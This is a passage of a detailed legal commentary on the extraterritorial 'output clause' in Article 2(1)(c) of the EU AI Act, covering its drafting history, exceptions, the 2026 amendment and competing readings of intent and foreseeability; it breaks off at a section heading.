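# Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act: the clause on AI outputs used in the Union

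## What does the clause say, and what was it meant to prevent?

Article 2(1)(c) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act extends the Act to organisations outside the Union when someone uses the output of their AI systems inside it. A company in Toronto or Bangalore can therefore fall under the Act without selling its software or having an office in Europe. Lawyers disagree about how far this "output clause" reaches.

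The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. Its design comes from product safety law, with heavier duties for greater risks. The Act bans a few practices outright. Short of a ban, its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, in categories such as recruitment or credit scoring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which developers build into many other systems. These rules apply to an organisation only if Article 2 brings it within the Act.

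### The definitions and the triggers

Most of the duties depend on a person's role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it on the applications it receives, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

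Article 3 defines two of these terms by reference to the Union. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use in the Union for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. Both definitions appear beside the current scope rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, an unofficial edition of the law.

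The Act does not define "output", but it comes closest in its definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A credit score, a generated photograph and a translated contract are all outputs under this definition. In 2023 the European Parliament (2024) proposed a recital under which output influences its environment "even by merely introducing new information to it". (Recitals are the numbered reasons that come before the articles of an EU law; they guide interpretation but are not binding.) The final Act omits that remark, but nothing in its definition of an AI system suggests a narrower idea of output.

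Article 2(1) lists the people to whom the Act applies, and its first three points do most of the work for foreign businesses:

- Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, or put AI systems into service there, wherever the provider is based.
- Point (b) covers deployers that have their place of establishment in the Union or are located there.
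- Point (c), the output clause, covers providers and deployers established or located in a third country, meaning any country outside the Union, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Point (a) depends on where the product is supplied, and point (b) on where the person who runs it is located. If a Canadian company sells recruitment software to a Dutch employer, point (a) covers the company and point (b) covers the employer. If the company instead runs the software in Canada and emails the employer a shortlist, no system has entered the Union market and no deployer in the Union is running one, so only point (c) could apply. Point (c) mentions only AI systems, whereas point (a) also names general-purpose AI models.

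The Act's definition of "provider" fits the output clause badly. A provider is someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines both as acts that happen in the Union. On a literal reading, a foreign developer that has done neither is not a provider, so the word "providers" in point (c) adds nothing to point (a). The lawmakers can hardly have intended this, because the recital behind the clause describes a system that nobody has placed on the market, put into service or used in the Union, and still lists providers among those the Act should cover. The definition of "deployer" avoids this problem because it depends on using a system, regardless of where.

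### The outsourcing example

The lawmakers justified the clause in Recital 22 by pointing to the "digital nature" of AI systems, which they took as a reason to apply the Act to certain systems even when they never enter the Union (European Commission, *Recital 22*). The recital's one example names no industry, so recruitment can serve as an illustration.

An employer in Lisbon has four thousand applications for forty posts. It hires a firm in a third country to assess them and sends it the applicants' files. In the recital the data are "lawfully collected in and transferred from the Union", so the example assumes that everyone has complied with data protection law and the gap lies elsewhere. The firm uses an AI system that would count as high-risk under the Act, and runs it on its own servers and under its own authority. It sends the employer a ranked list. The employer interviews the applicants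 at the top and does not contact the rest.

Without the output clause, the foreign firm would have no duties under the Act. Point (a) does not apply because the firm gave the employer only a list and did not supply the system to anyone in the Union. The firm uses the system itself, but it does so abroad, which does not count as putting it into service in the Union. Point (b) does not apply because the firm is neither established nor located in the Union. The remaining points of Article 2(1) cover importers and distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their own product, representatives appointed in the Union by foreign providers, and affected persons located in the Union. Nobody in the example imports or distributes the system or builds it into a product. The applicants in Portugal are affected persons, but their presence on the list puts no duty on the firm.

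The Lisbon employer would probably escape the Act's duties as well. In the recital's example, the system is not "used in the Union", because the foreign operator uses it and the Union firm receives the output. One could argue instead that a client in the Union who dictates the criteria and the timetable is using the system under its authority through a contractor. But on the recital's reading, an employer could benefit from a high-risk system without taking on any of the duties attached to it, by buying the result as a service. The applicants would be affected just as if the employer had run the system in its own office, but they would not have the protections.

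Recital 22 gives two aims for the clause: to prevent circumvention of the Act, and to protect people located in the Union effectively. Both aims apply in the outsourcing example, but not in every case. Circumvention suggests someone who would otherwise be subject to the rules and arranges matters to avoid them, or at least a foreign operator who knows that the work is for a client in the Union. People in the Union may need protection even without such a person. An applicant in Porto whom a defective system rejects is no better off because the foreign firm never thought about Europe. A Union company might also import an AI-generated forecast of copper prices. That is output used in the Union on any ordinary reading, but it is hard to name an individual whom the Act would then be protecting. The article itself requires only that the output be used in the Union, whether or not anyone is avoiding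 the rules or being harmed.

### How the wording changed

The final article does not include two phrases that appeared during the negotiations, each of which would have tied the clause more closely to one of its two aims. The first, "intended to be used", concerns the foreign operator's intentions, and the second, "whose effects impact natural persons located in the Union", concerns the people affected.

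The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from November 2021, reprints the Commission's proposed article alongside Italy's comments. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* contains the accompanying recital, then numbered 11. The Council agreed its negotiating position, known as a general approach, in December 2022 and set it out in document 14954/22, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Parliament adopted Amendment 146 to the article and Amendment 30 to the recital on 14 June 2023. The early texts use "users" where the final Act uses "deployers".

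| Text | Condition in Article 2(1)(c) | Condition in the recital | Does the recital's example include "whose effects impact natural persons located in the Union"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | output "is used in the Union" | output "is used in the Union" | Yes |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | output "is used in the Union" | output "is used in the Union" | No |
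| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | output "is intended to be used in the Union" | output "is intended to be used in the Union" | Yes |
| Final Act, 2024 | output "is used in the Union" | output "is intended to be used in the Union" | No |

In the final text, the article kept the condition on which the Commission and the Council agreed, but the recital took the word "intended" from Parliament's version. The recital's example also dropped the words about effects, as the Council's version had. Each institution's article and recital had matched until the last round, so the mismatch arose in the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission merge their texts. The legal weight of "intended" in the recital is contested.

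The phrase about effects was never a condition of the rule. It appeared in the sentence introducing the outsourcing example, where it described the high-risk activity. In the Commission's draft, neither the article nor the recital's operative sentence, which begins with circumvention, contained it. Removing the phrase broadened the example but did not change the rule. Someone who wants to read an effects requirement into the clause has lost some helpful context, but could never have cited the phrase as the test.

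None of the Council or trilogue papers that have come to light explains why the negotiators made either change. The fullest set of early reactions is the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from 17 member states, also from November 2021. Denmark supported "a level playing field" but found it "still unclear how article 2.1.c can be enforced in practice". Poland wanted to add the words "by seat or by branch" to clarify what it means for a provider or user to be located somewhere. The Council blacked out one passage beside the clause before releasing the table. Nothing legible there concerns the operator's intentions or the effects on people.

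Portugal's comment in the same table addressed the opening of Article 2(1), but it is more relevant to the output clause than to the neighbouring points. Researchers and developers routinely upload models to public repositories, and Portugal feared that the Act might regulate them or the repositories' operators even though they had not placed anything on the market or put it into service in the Union. Point (c) can have that effect, whereas point (a) applies only when one of those acts has occurred. Article 2(12) of the final Act partly addresses this concern by exempting free and open-source systems. The exemption does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the Act's bans or transparency rules cover it.

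The later Council papers give no more explanation. In October 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a fourth compromise draft, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022). Its cover note gives reasons for edits as small as the return of the word "remote" to a definition, but doesn't mention Recital 11 or the output clause. This omission is weak evidence, because the note lists only the main changes since the previous draft, and the phrase about effects may have been removed earlier. The phrase was gone by the time of the general approach, whose cover note doesn't mention the recital or the clause either.

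The reasons for these changes can only be guessed at. The drafters may have thought the words about effects redundant, since most high-risk categories already concern people's safety or rights. Parliament may have agreed to drop "intended" from the article in exchange for keeping it in the recital, a common kind of bargain in a trilogue. Or the drafters may have merged two columns of text without making them consistent. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side table of the three institutions' texts from December 2023, shows how much material the negotiators were reconciling at once. No published document gives a reason to think the treatment of "intended" was a bargain rather than a mistake.

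### Exceptions for outputs and foreign authorities

Without exceptions, a rule based on where AI outputs are used would cover some foreign bodies that lawmakers did not want to regulate. Article 2 has three exceptions for them.

Article 2(3) exempts military, defence and national security uses from the Act. One part covers systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for those purposes. Because the output clause could otherwise bring foreign systems under the Act, a further subparagraph exempts systems that are neither on the market nor in service in the Union but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. For example, the Act does not apply to a foreign contractor that analyses satellite images with AI and sends the results to a member state's defence ministry. The exemption applies to private companies as well as armies. Since the use must be exclusively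 for those purposes, the exemption would presumably no longer hold if the ministry passed the same analyses to the ordinary police for criminal investigations.

The Commission's 2021 draft had only a short exemption for systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and it did not mention outputs. The Council widened the exemption in its general approach, on the grounds that national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties and that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in military and defence activities.

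Article 2(4) makes an exception for public authorities in third countries, such as police and courts, and for international organisations when they use AI systems under international cooperation or agreements with the Union or a member state on law enforcement and judicial matters. Suppose a police force outside the Union runs a suspect's photograph through a face-matching system at the request of French investigators and sends back a name. The output is used in France, so the clause would apply to the foreign force as a deployer. Article 2(4) exempts the force, provided that its country has adequate safeguards for fundamental rights and freedoms.

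The 2021 version required an international agreement and had no proviso about safeguards. The final exception is looser because cooperation without a formal agreement can be enough, and stricter because it adds that proviso. In its 2021 comments (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence Act*), Belgium had asked for a clearer account of how the Act would apply to third countries under this paragraph. Recital 22 now supplies some of that detail. The exception may extend to bodies that a third country entrusts with specific tasks in support of such cooperation. The authorities that supervise police and courts under the Act should assess the safeguards. The French investigators remain accountable for their own use of the name they receive, whatever the status of the force that sent it.

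Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", if their developers built them "specifically" for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole purpose". Belgium and other member states had asked for an explicit research exemption, and the general approach contained one that extended to outputs. Under the exemption, a laboratory in Seoul can share the predictions of a purpose-built research model with colleagues in Heidelberg without coming under the Act. The words "specifically" and "sole" exclude a commercial system that scientists happen to use, and a recital in the Council's October 2022 draft likewise said that any other AI system used in research should remain subject to the rules.

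These exceptions also help show how the lawmakers understood their own text. Article 2(4) applies to foreign authorities "falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1", so the lawmakers assumed that Article 2(1) could bring a foreign police force under the Act. In the subparagraph on military outputs, they wrote "is used", as in the output clause, and did not mention intention.

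### The 2026 amendment

In 2026 the Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose stated purpose is to simplify implementation of the rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). The regulation changed Article 2 in three places but did not change the output clause. The edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together and marks no change in point (c). A second consolidated version, also headed *Article 2*, has the same wording for that point.

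The changes elsewhere in the article are technical. Paragraph 2, which covers high-risk systems in products with their own EU safety legislation, such as vehicles and aircraft, has a revised list of the provisions that apply to those systems. Paragraph 7, on the Act's relationship to data protection law, now refers to Article 4a of the Act instead of Article 10(5). A new paragraph 13 allows the Commission to limit certain duties for high-risk systems connected with other regulated products, if the legislation on those products already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. A foreign manufacturer that the output clause brings within the Act might eventually have lighter duties under paragraph 13, but the amendment does not narrow the clause or resolve the mismatch over "intended".

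## When is an output used in the Union, and must that use be intended?

Some cases depend entirely on whether the output clause requires intent. In *The EU AI Act's extraterritorial scope*, published in 2024 shortly before the Act itself, White & Case lawyers Hickman and Harper gave the example of a UK graphic design company that uses a commercial AI image generator to make a logo for a Moroccan client. The client later opens an office in France and uses the logo to market its services there.

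Read literally, Article 2(1)(c) makes the Act apply to the design company. The company is a deployer because it runs the image generator under its own authority, the logo is "content" and therefore an output, and the client uses it in France. The company need not have known about the French office. The recital (which Hickman and Harper cite under its draft number, 11) leads to the opposite result, because nobody intended the logo for the Union when the company made it.

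On the literal reading, a contract forbidding the client to use the logo in the Union would not help the designer, because the logo would still be in use there if the client broke the contract. Hickman and Harper conclude that any provider or deployer in the world risks coming under the Act through events beyond its control. They are unsure whether courts will consider intention when interpreting the article, and advise caution. Freshfields, another law firm, describes the rule to clients using the recital's phrase "intended to be used in the EU", which does not appear in the article.

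### What a recital can do

The anti-circumvention purpose favours an intent requirement, since a designer who makes a logo for a shop in Casablanca is not getting round European law. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a provider of a high-risk system must make it comply before placing it on the market or putting it into service. A foreign provider that learns of a use in France two years later can no longer meet that deadline. The literal reading is therefore hard to reconcile with the general principle of legal certainty in EU law, under which people should be able to know their obligations in advance.

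The binding text, however, does not say that the use must be intended, and the lawmakers could have written that condition, since they relied on intention elsewhere in the Act. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and much of the high-risk classification depends on that definition. A court could also treat the omission of Parliament's "intended" from the article as a rejection of the condition, although the omission may have been an accident.

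The Court of Justice, which has the last word on EU law, has consistently held that recitals cannot directly create rights or duties, according to the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. He cites two judgments, C-136/04 and C-134/08, in objecting to Recital 106. Under that recital, developers of general-purpose AI models should follow a policy of respecting EU copyright law even if they trained the model abroad. Quintais objects that this extends a duty beyond the article the recital accompanies.

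His objection applies only partly to Recital 22, because that recital would narrow the article and so impose no new duty on anyone. Under the same line of cases, however, a recital also can't justify departing from an act's provisions or reading them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. The recital's effect therefore depends largely on how clear the words "is used in the Union" are. If a court thinks that advertising in France is plainly use in the Union, a separate condition of intent would contradict the article. If it finds "used" ambiguous, it can consult the recital to choose between the possible meanings. It seems easier to read in a mild requirement this way, such as knowledge or foreseeability, than to require proof that the foreign operator was aiming at Europe.

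Any such requirement also has to specify whose state of mind counts. In the logo example, it could be that of the developer of the image generator, the designer or the client. In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Benedikt Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at Marburg, rules out the provider because providers generally do not care what happens to their systems' outputs. He looks instead to the deployer, or to the private individual who runs the system, and thinks knowledge should be enough. He doubts there will be many cases in which that person does not know they are using an output in the Union.

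This is plausible when one person both runs the system and uses the result. But in the logo example, the designer runs the generator and the client uses the logo, so the person who knows about the plan to use it in France is not the deployer. If the client mentions that plan before delivery, a knowledge test would bring the designer within the Act. But it would be odd for the Act to start applying because the designer happens to see the logo in Paris three years later. Bartylla's choice also makes the provider's position depend on what somebody else knows, though he softens this with a separate limit based on proportionality.

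### The Commission's foreseeability limit

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, come closest to an official answer. They explain Article 50, whose duties include telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, marking AI-generated content and labelling deep fakes.

The Commission limits the output clause differently for providers and deployers. If a foreign provider's interactive or generative system is neither on the market nor in service in the Union, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger the duties. A foreign deployer has them if it "itself foresees" that people will disseminate and use the output in the Union. The Commission means a deployer that directs or authorises distribution there, and includes anyone who posts a deep fake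 on the globally accessible internet. A deployer has no such duties if the content reaches audiences in the Union through channels it can neither foresee nor control.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, issued for consultation in May 2026, contained neither limit. The draft repeated the article's rule, then gave the example of a generative system marketed only outside the Union, whose provider might have to mark its outputs if they "are intended to be used in the Union". The final version dropped that example and the recital's word "intended". Its footnote on foreign providers cites Article 2(1)(c) and Recital 22 together, so the Commission presumably derives the limit from the recital, but it doesn't explain how.

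The table applies each reading to the designer. The last row assumes that the Commission's approach extends beyond Article 50.

| Reading | Client never mentions Europe | Client says it will open a French office | Client breaks a promise not to use the logo in the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal article | Act applies | Act applies | Act applies |
| Recital's "intended" | Does not apply | Arguable | Does not apply |
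| Knowledge is enough | Does not apply | Act applies | Does not apply |
| Commission's foreseeability limit | Probably does not apply | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |

The first column includes "probably" because of the word "authorising". Clients usually want to be able to use a logo anywhere, and a designer who grants worldwide rights has arguably authorised its use in France.

The Commission's wording for deployers leaves another gap. "Itself foresees" refers to what the deployer actually foresaw, while "unforeseeable" refers to what it could have foreseen. A Brazilian broadcaster that shows a deep fake on local television may give no thought to Portugal, although it could easily have guessed that viewers would repost the clip there. Neither sentence clearly covers this case. The example of the global internet also gives regulators broad reach, since almost anyone who publishes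 online can foresee some readers in Europe.

The guidelines are not binding and cover only the transparency duties, so a foreign recruiter or credit scorer can cite them only by analogy. Even where those duties do not apply to a provider, national authorities may still treat its outputs as non-compliant. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers about the guidelines, repeats the rule for foreign providers but omits the foreseeability limit. The general questions on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk have no entry on "used in the Union".

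Only the Court of Justice can interpret the clause authoritatively, and the Commission cites no judgment in its paragraphs on foreign providers and deployers. Enforcement of the Act began only in August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, so the most important disputes about the clause may take years to reach the Court.

### Where is an output used?

Even when it is clear what the foreign operator foresaw, it can be unclear where the output is used. Bartylla distinguishes two situations. In "AI-outsourcing", the case the recital describes, someone abroad runs the system and delivers the output to a client in the Union. In "AI-offshoring", the person who wants the output runs the system abroad themselves.

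For outsourcing, he proposes asking whether the foreign firm would have placed the AI system on the Union market if it had supplied the system itself instead of its output. If so, the output is used in the Union. This test covers the ranking of applicants that the Lisbon employer buys. It does not cover the Moroccan client's logo, at least at the time of delivery, because supplying an image generator to a company in Morocco does not place it on the Union market. The logo designer would therefore fall outside the clause without any inquiry into intent. But the test depends only on the immediate recipient, so a Union company could avoid the clause by having a sister company abroad receive the ranking and pass it on.

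Offshoring is harder because nobody delivers anything to a client in the Union. One of Bartylla's examples is a company that uses AI at its foreign head office to evaluate applicants for a post in the Union. Another is a foreign dating app that matches users in the Union using a banned kind of biometric categorisation, such as software that infers sexual orientation from people's faces. In most cases, Bartylla rejects the intuitive answer that an output is used in the Union whenever the activity creates a risk for someone there. He proposes a three-step test instead.

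He begins with systems that control a physical environment. Their output is used where that environment is, because the article refers to the place of use. An AI system that regulates the temperature of a server farm can be high-risk. If the farm is outside the Union, the system's output is used outside the Union, even if hospitals in Spain depend on the servers. This step is the closest to the text and the easiest to apply, but it leaves the hospitals' patients without the Act's protection, despite the recital's aim of protecting people in the Union effectively. If the same software also sends failure forecasts to engineers in Dublin, they are using an output in the Union.

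If the system does not control a physical environment, Bartylla asks whether another EU law covers the same activity and addresses essentially similar risks. If so, the territorial scope of that law decides whether the output is used in the Union. EU banking law covers credit rating, anti-discrimination law covers employment decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most processing of personal data. For the dating app, the main question would be whether its operator envisages offering the service to people in the Union, which is the GDPR's test for many foreign businesses. An app that advertises in Germany would be covered, but an app for Korean students might not be, even if a few of them keep using it after moving to Berlin and see their matches there.

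The head office example shows why borrowing another law's scope is difficult. EU anti-discrimination law presumably covers recruitment for a job in the Union, which would make this a use in the Union. But its main directives bind the member states, which put them into national law, and contain no territorial rule like the GDPR's. The GDPR also covers data like the applicants' files, but whether it applies to this company may depend on whether the company already has an office in the Union. Bartylla's post does not say which law prevails if two of them cover the same activity and disagree. The words "essentially similar risks" will also be disputed, since a law on personal data and a law on unreliable software overlap only in part.

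Bartylla gives three reasons for this step. First, other EU laws already balance protection against cross-border business. Banking law, for instance, exempts some relationships that the customer alone initiated. Second, he sees no sign that the AI Act was meant to disturb that balance. Third, borrowing the scope of those laws would make a vague phrase more predictable.

His remaining reason is the structure of Article 2. Point (g) of Article 2(1) applies the Act to affected persons located in the Union. Parliament's version of that point covered only systems on the market or in service in the Union, so it did not extend the Act to any new systems. The final text lacks this restriction, but Bartylla finds no evidence of a change in policy, and he notes that point (g), unlike points (a) and (c), does not mention providers in third countries. He argues that if the location of affected people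 were enough under point (c), the output clause would cover systems that lawmakers had kept out of point (g).

The argument is ingenious, but it depends on words that the lawmakers removed. Anyone who reads the removal of "intended" from point (c) as a rejection of intent must explain why the removal of Parliament's restriction from point (g) is not also a rejection of that restriction. If the lawmakers had wanted the GDPR's territorial scope, they could have copied it. Instead, they wrote a different rule for systems that they thought existing law did not adequately address.

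Bartylla turns to the affected person only when neither of these approaches applies. In that case, he considers the output to be used wherever that person is. His examples are the systems covered by Article 50 and AI used in arbitration. He concedes that the result is very broad. A deep fake can affect viewers in every country at once, so the Commission's foreseeability limit matters most for these cases.

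Germany's Bundesnetzagentur would apparently go further. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act covers AI systems sold in the Union and those whose use "has an impact on people in the EU". Taken literally, this makes the affected person's location decisive in every case, so the Act would cover the foreign server farm. It would also exclude the Union company that buys a forecast of copper prices, unless the forecast affected someone in the Union. But this one-sentence summary is written for the general public and gives no reasoning, so it carries little weight as an interpretation of Article 2(1)(c).

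### Access, reuse and human review

Everyday business cases can also be hard to classify. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) studied how organisations in four African countries can prepare for the Act. They found little authoritative guidance on incidental access, secondary use, group-wide dashboards or outputs that pass through human reviewers. They suggest that organisations record where each output goes, who can access it, which decisions it influences and whether the contract permits use in the Union.

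"Used" suggests more than having access to an output. Suppose a company in São Paulo scores its employees' performance with AI and puts the results on a dashboard that every office can open. If nobody in the Madrid office ever consults it, it is hard to say that anyone there has used an output. If a manager in Madrid relies on the scores to decide promotions in Spain, the output is used in the Union on any reading. The case is harder if the manager works in Madrid but supervises only staff in Brazil. A literal reading would cover this case because the use takes place in the Union, but a reading based on affected persons would not, because those affected are elsewhere.

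The clause can apply even if the output never leaves the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers an AI developer that runs a powerful system abroad to speed up its own research and shares the results with its staff in the Union. The paper argues that point (c) could cover the developer if those staff use the results in their work, even though the developer never released the system. The exemption for scientific research might still apply.

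Later reuse is a more general form of the logo problem. The Commission's limit helps a foreign provider when the reuse is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. It does little for an American photo agency that sells AI-generated pictures under worldwide licences, because those licences allow a Belgian magazine to print them.

A person outside the Union may also use an AI output to make a decision for someone in the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the Act's duties, describes the argument that only the human decision then reaches the Union, not the AI output. The argument has some textual support. If a recruiter in Manila reads an AI ranking, interviews ten people and recommends three of them to the Lisbon employer, the ranking itself never leaves the Philippines.

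Okoro and Radeljić reply that an output may still be "used" where it informs or supports a decision. The Act's examples of outputs include recommendations, which exist to inform decisions, so human involvement can hardly stop something from being an output. The law firm Arthur Cox reports a similar position in the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk because it does not change what the system is meant to do or the field it is meant for. But that position concerns classification and does not settle where the recruiter in Manila used the ranking. The purpose of the clause counts against her firm, because lawmakers wrote it for this kind of outsourcing and a brief human check abroad would otherwise be enough to avoid it.

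It is harder to say how much a person can change before the result stops being the system's output. The Commission's standard for published text on matters of public interest could serve as a guide. A publisher need not label such text as AI-generated if someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but checking the spelling is not enough. This exception removes only a labelling duty, and it assumes that the reviewed text is still AI-generated. A court might still draw a similar line for the output clause. A recruiter who only corrects the format of a ranking would then be passing on an AI output, but one who assesses every applicant afresh and reaches her own conclusions might not be.

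## Whom does the clause bind, and to which duties?

An organisation can fall within the scope of the AI Act and still have almost no duties under it. Article 2 determines whom the Act can bind, but each duty has its own conditions about who owes it, which kind of system it covers and what event triggers it. Many of those events never happen for a foreign organisation whose system has never entered the Union market.

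### Can a provider exist outside the Union market?

The definition of "provider" is circular when applied to the output clause, because the definition depends on acts in the Union, while the clause is meant for systems that never enter the Union market.

One solution is to accept the literal result that, in practice, the clause binds only foreign deployers. The argument for this reading is that the definitions apply to the whole Act, and a business that risks a large fine should be able to rely on them. The clause would still cover the outsourcing firm in Recital 22, which is a deployer because it runs the system itself, but not a separate developer that supplied the firm. The Act's requirements on training data, accuracy and technical documentation would then bind nobody, because they are addressed to providers.

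The alternative is to read "provider" in point (c) as including anyone who develops a system and supplies it under their own name anywhere in the world. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave words without effect, and Recital 22 also names providers. The exemption for military outputs in Article 2(3) gives weaker support. It implies that the Act could otherwise apply to systems outside the Union market, but that would be true even if the clause bound only deployers.

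The text of the definition of "putting into service" might allow the wider meaning. Article 3(11) covers supplying a system to a deployer for its first use "or for own use in the Union". The words "in the Union" probably apply to both kinds of supply. If they apply only to "own use", a vendor in Singapore that supplies a customer in Singapore has put its system into service and is a provider, so point (c) would apply to the vendor once someone used the output in the Union. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that the meaning of "in the Union" in this definition is unclear. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which the paper cites, supports applying the words to both kinds of supply, since it ties putting into service to first use within the Union.

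Commentators mostly assume the wider reading without arguing for it. Bartylla treats foreign providers as bound, and so does Yusifli (2024) in *The ‘Bouncing Ball’ Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a report on what the Act means for employers and workers. The Commission's transparency guidelines rest on the same assumption, since their foreseeability limit for providers outside the Union market would be pointless if the clause did not bind such providers. The guidelines are the best available sign of how authorities will read the clause.

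The wider reading burdens developers. Bartylla points out that the person who uses the output triggers the rule, but the provider bears most of the consequences. He thinks this would be disproportionate under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights if the provider had done everything reasonable to prevent use in the Union, for example by building warnings into the system. Courts don't have to accept this argument, so a developer who relies on it is taking a risk.

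### What triggers each duty

The table shows which duties can arise from the output clause alone, when nobody has supplied the system to the Union. The dates come from the amended Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and from the preamble to the amending regulation, reprinted as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Duty | Triggering event | Applies from | Can it follow from the output clause alone? |
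|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4), for providers and deployers | None beyond having the role | 2 February 2025; the 2026 amendment softened it | Yes |
| Bans (Article 5) | Placing on the market, putting into service or, for most bans, use | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans added in 2026 | Yes, for use |
| High-risk duties of providers (Article 16) | Mostly placing on the market or putting into service | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Only on the wider reading of "provider" |
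| Authorised representative (Article 22), for foreign providers of high-risk systems | Making the system available on the Union market | As for Article 16 | Apparently not |
| High-risk duties of deployers (Article 26) | Use of the system | As for Article 16 | Yes |
| Chatbot notices and marking of generated content (Article 50), for providers | Providing an interactive or generative system | 2 August 2026; for marking, 2 December 2026 if the system was on the market before August | Only on the wider reading, and within the Commission's foreseeability limit |
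| Labels for deep fakes and certain texts, notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (Article 50), for deployers | Publishing the content or exposing people to the system | 2 August 2026 | Yes, within the Commission's limit |

If matches from Bartylla's foreign dating app count as output used in the Union, the company behind the app can break the Act's ban on biometric categorisation simply by using the software, even if it has never supplied the software to anyone.

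The bans added in 2026 concern AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. For providers, according to Recital 12 of the amending regulation, the bans cover only placing on the market and putting into service, while for deployers they cover use for the purpose of making such material. Under the literal definitions, a foreign developer that keeps its "nudification" app out of the Union therefore does not break the ban. A foreign business that makes such images with the app and publishes them to a Union audience may break it.

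Before placing a high-risk system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and, for most of the listed uses, register the system in an EU database. These steps have no obvious deadline when only the system's output is used in the Union. The general duty to make the system meet the Act's technical requirements is easier to apply, because Article 16 does not tie it to a particular event.

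### A foreign employer

A shipping company in Singapore with no office in the Union wants to hire its first sales manager in Rotterdam. Its head office uses AI to rank the applicants and sends the list to a freelance recruiter there, who interviews the top ten. The company is a deployer, and the recruiter is using the output in the Union.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that summarises the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system. The Act exempts systems on the high-risk list that perform only minor tasks, unless they profile people, which ranking applicants almost certainly involves. From 2 December 2027, the company must therefore follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company controls the input data, it must make sure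 they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

Article 86 lets a rejected applicant ask the company to explain the system's role in the decision. The amendment did not postpone that article, but it did postpone the high-risk classification on which the right depends. Yusifli also concludes that the Act covers foreign employers who use high-risk AI to monitor and evaluate workers in the Union. She describes them as employers who "intend to use AI systems in the EU", so she reads the clause together with its recital.

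Suppose the company bought the software from a vendor that sells only in Asia. A deployer's duties presuppose that the provider has met its own, but this software may lack adequate instructions or fail to keep the right logs. Nothing in Article 26 expressly requires a private deployer to check that the system has passed a conformity assessment, so the company could meet its own duties with a system that nobody has tested for bias against Dutch applicants. If the clause does not bind the vendor, this gap in the applicants' protection remains.

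If the company built the software itself, its obligations depend almost entirely on the definition of "provider", and so does most of its cost of compliance. It supplied the system for its own use in Singapore, so on the literal reading it is only a deployer. On the wider reading it is also a provider, and needs a risk management system, controls on training data, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Yusifli adopts the wider reading. In her example, an employer outside the Union creates a tool for screening candidates and uses it mostly in a third country, but must make sure the tool complies if it is intended to be used in the Union. She does not discuss the circular definition.

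The transitional rules appear to treat a system more strictly if only its output reaches the Union. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit was placed on the market or put into service in the Union. A ranking tool that a vendor has sold in the Netherlands since 2025 would therefore qualify for the exemption, but the same tool apparently would not if a company had used it since 2025 in Singapore and only its rankings had reached Rotterdam. The lawmakers can hardly have wanted this difference, and probably did not think of the second case.

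### The logo

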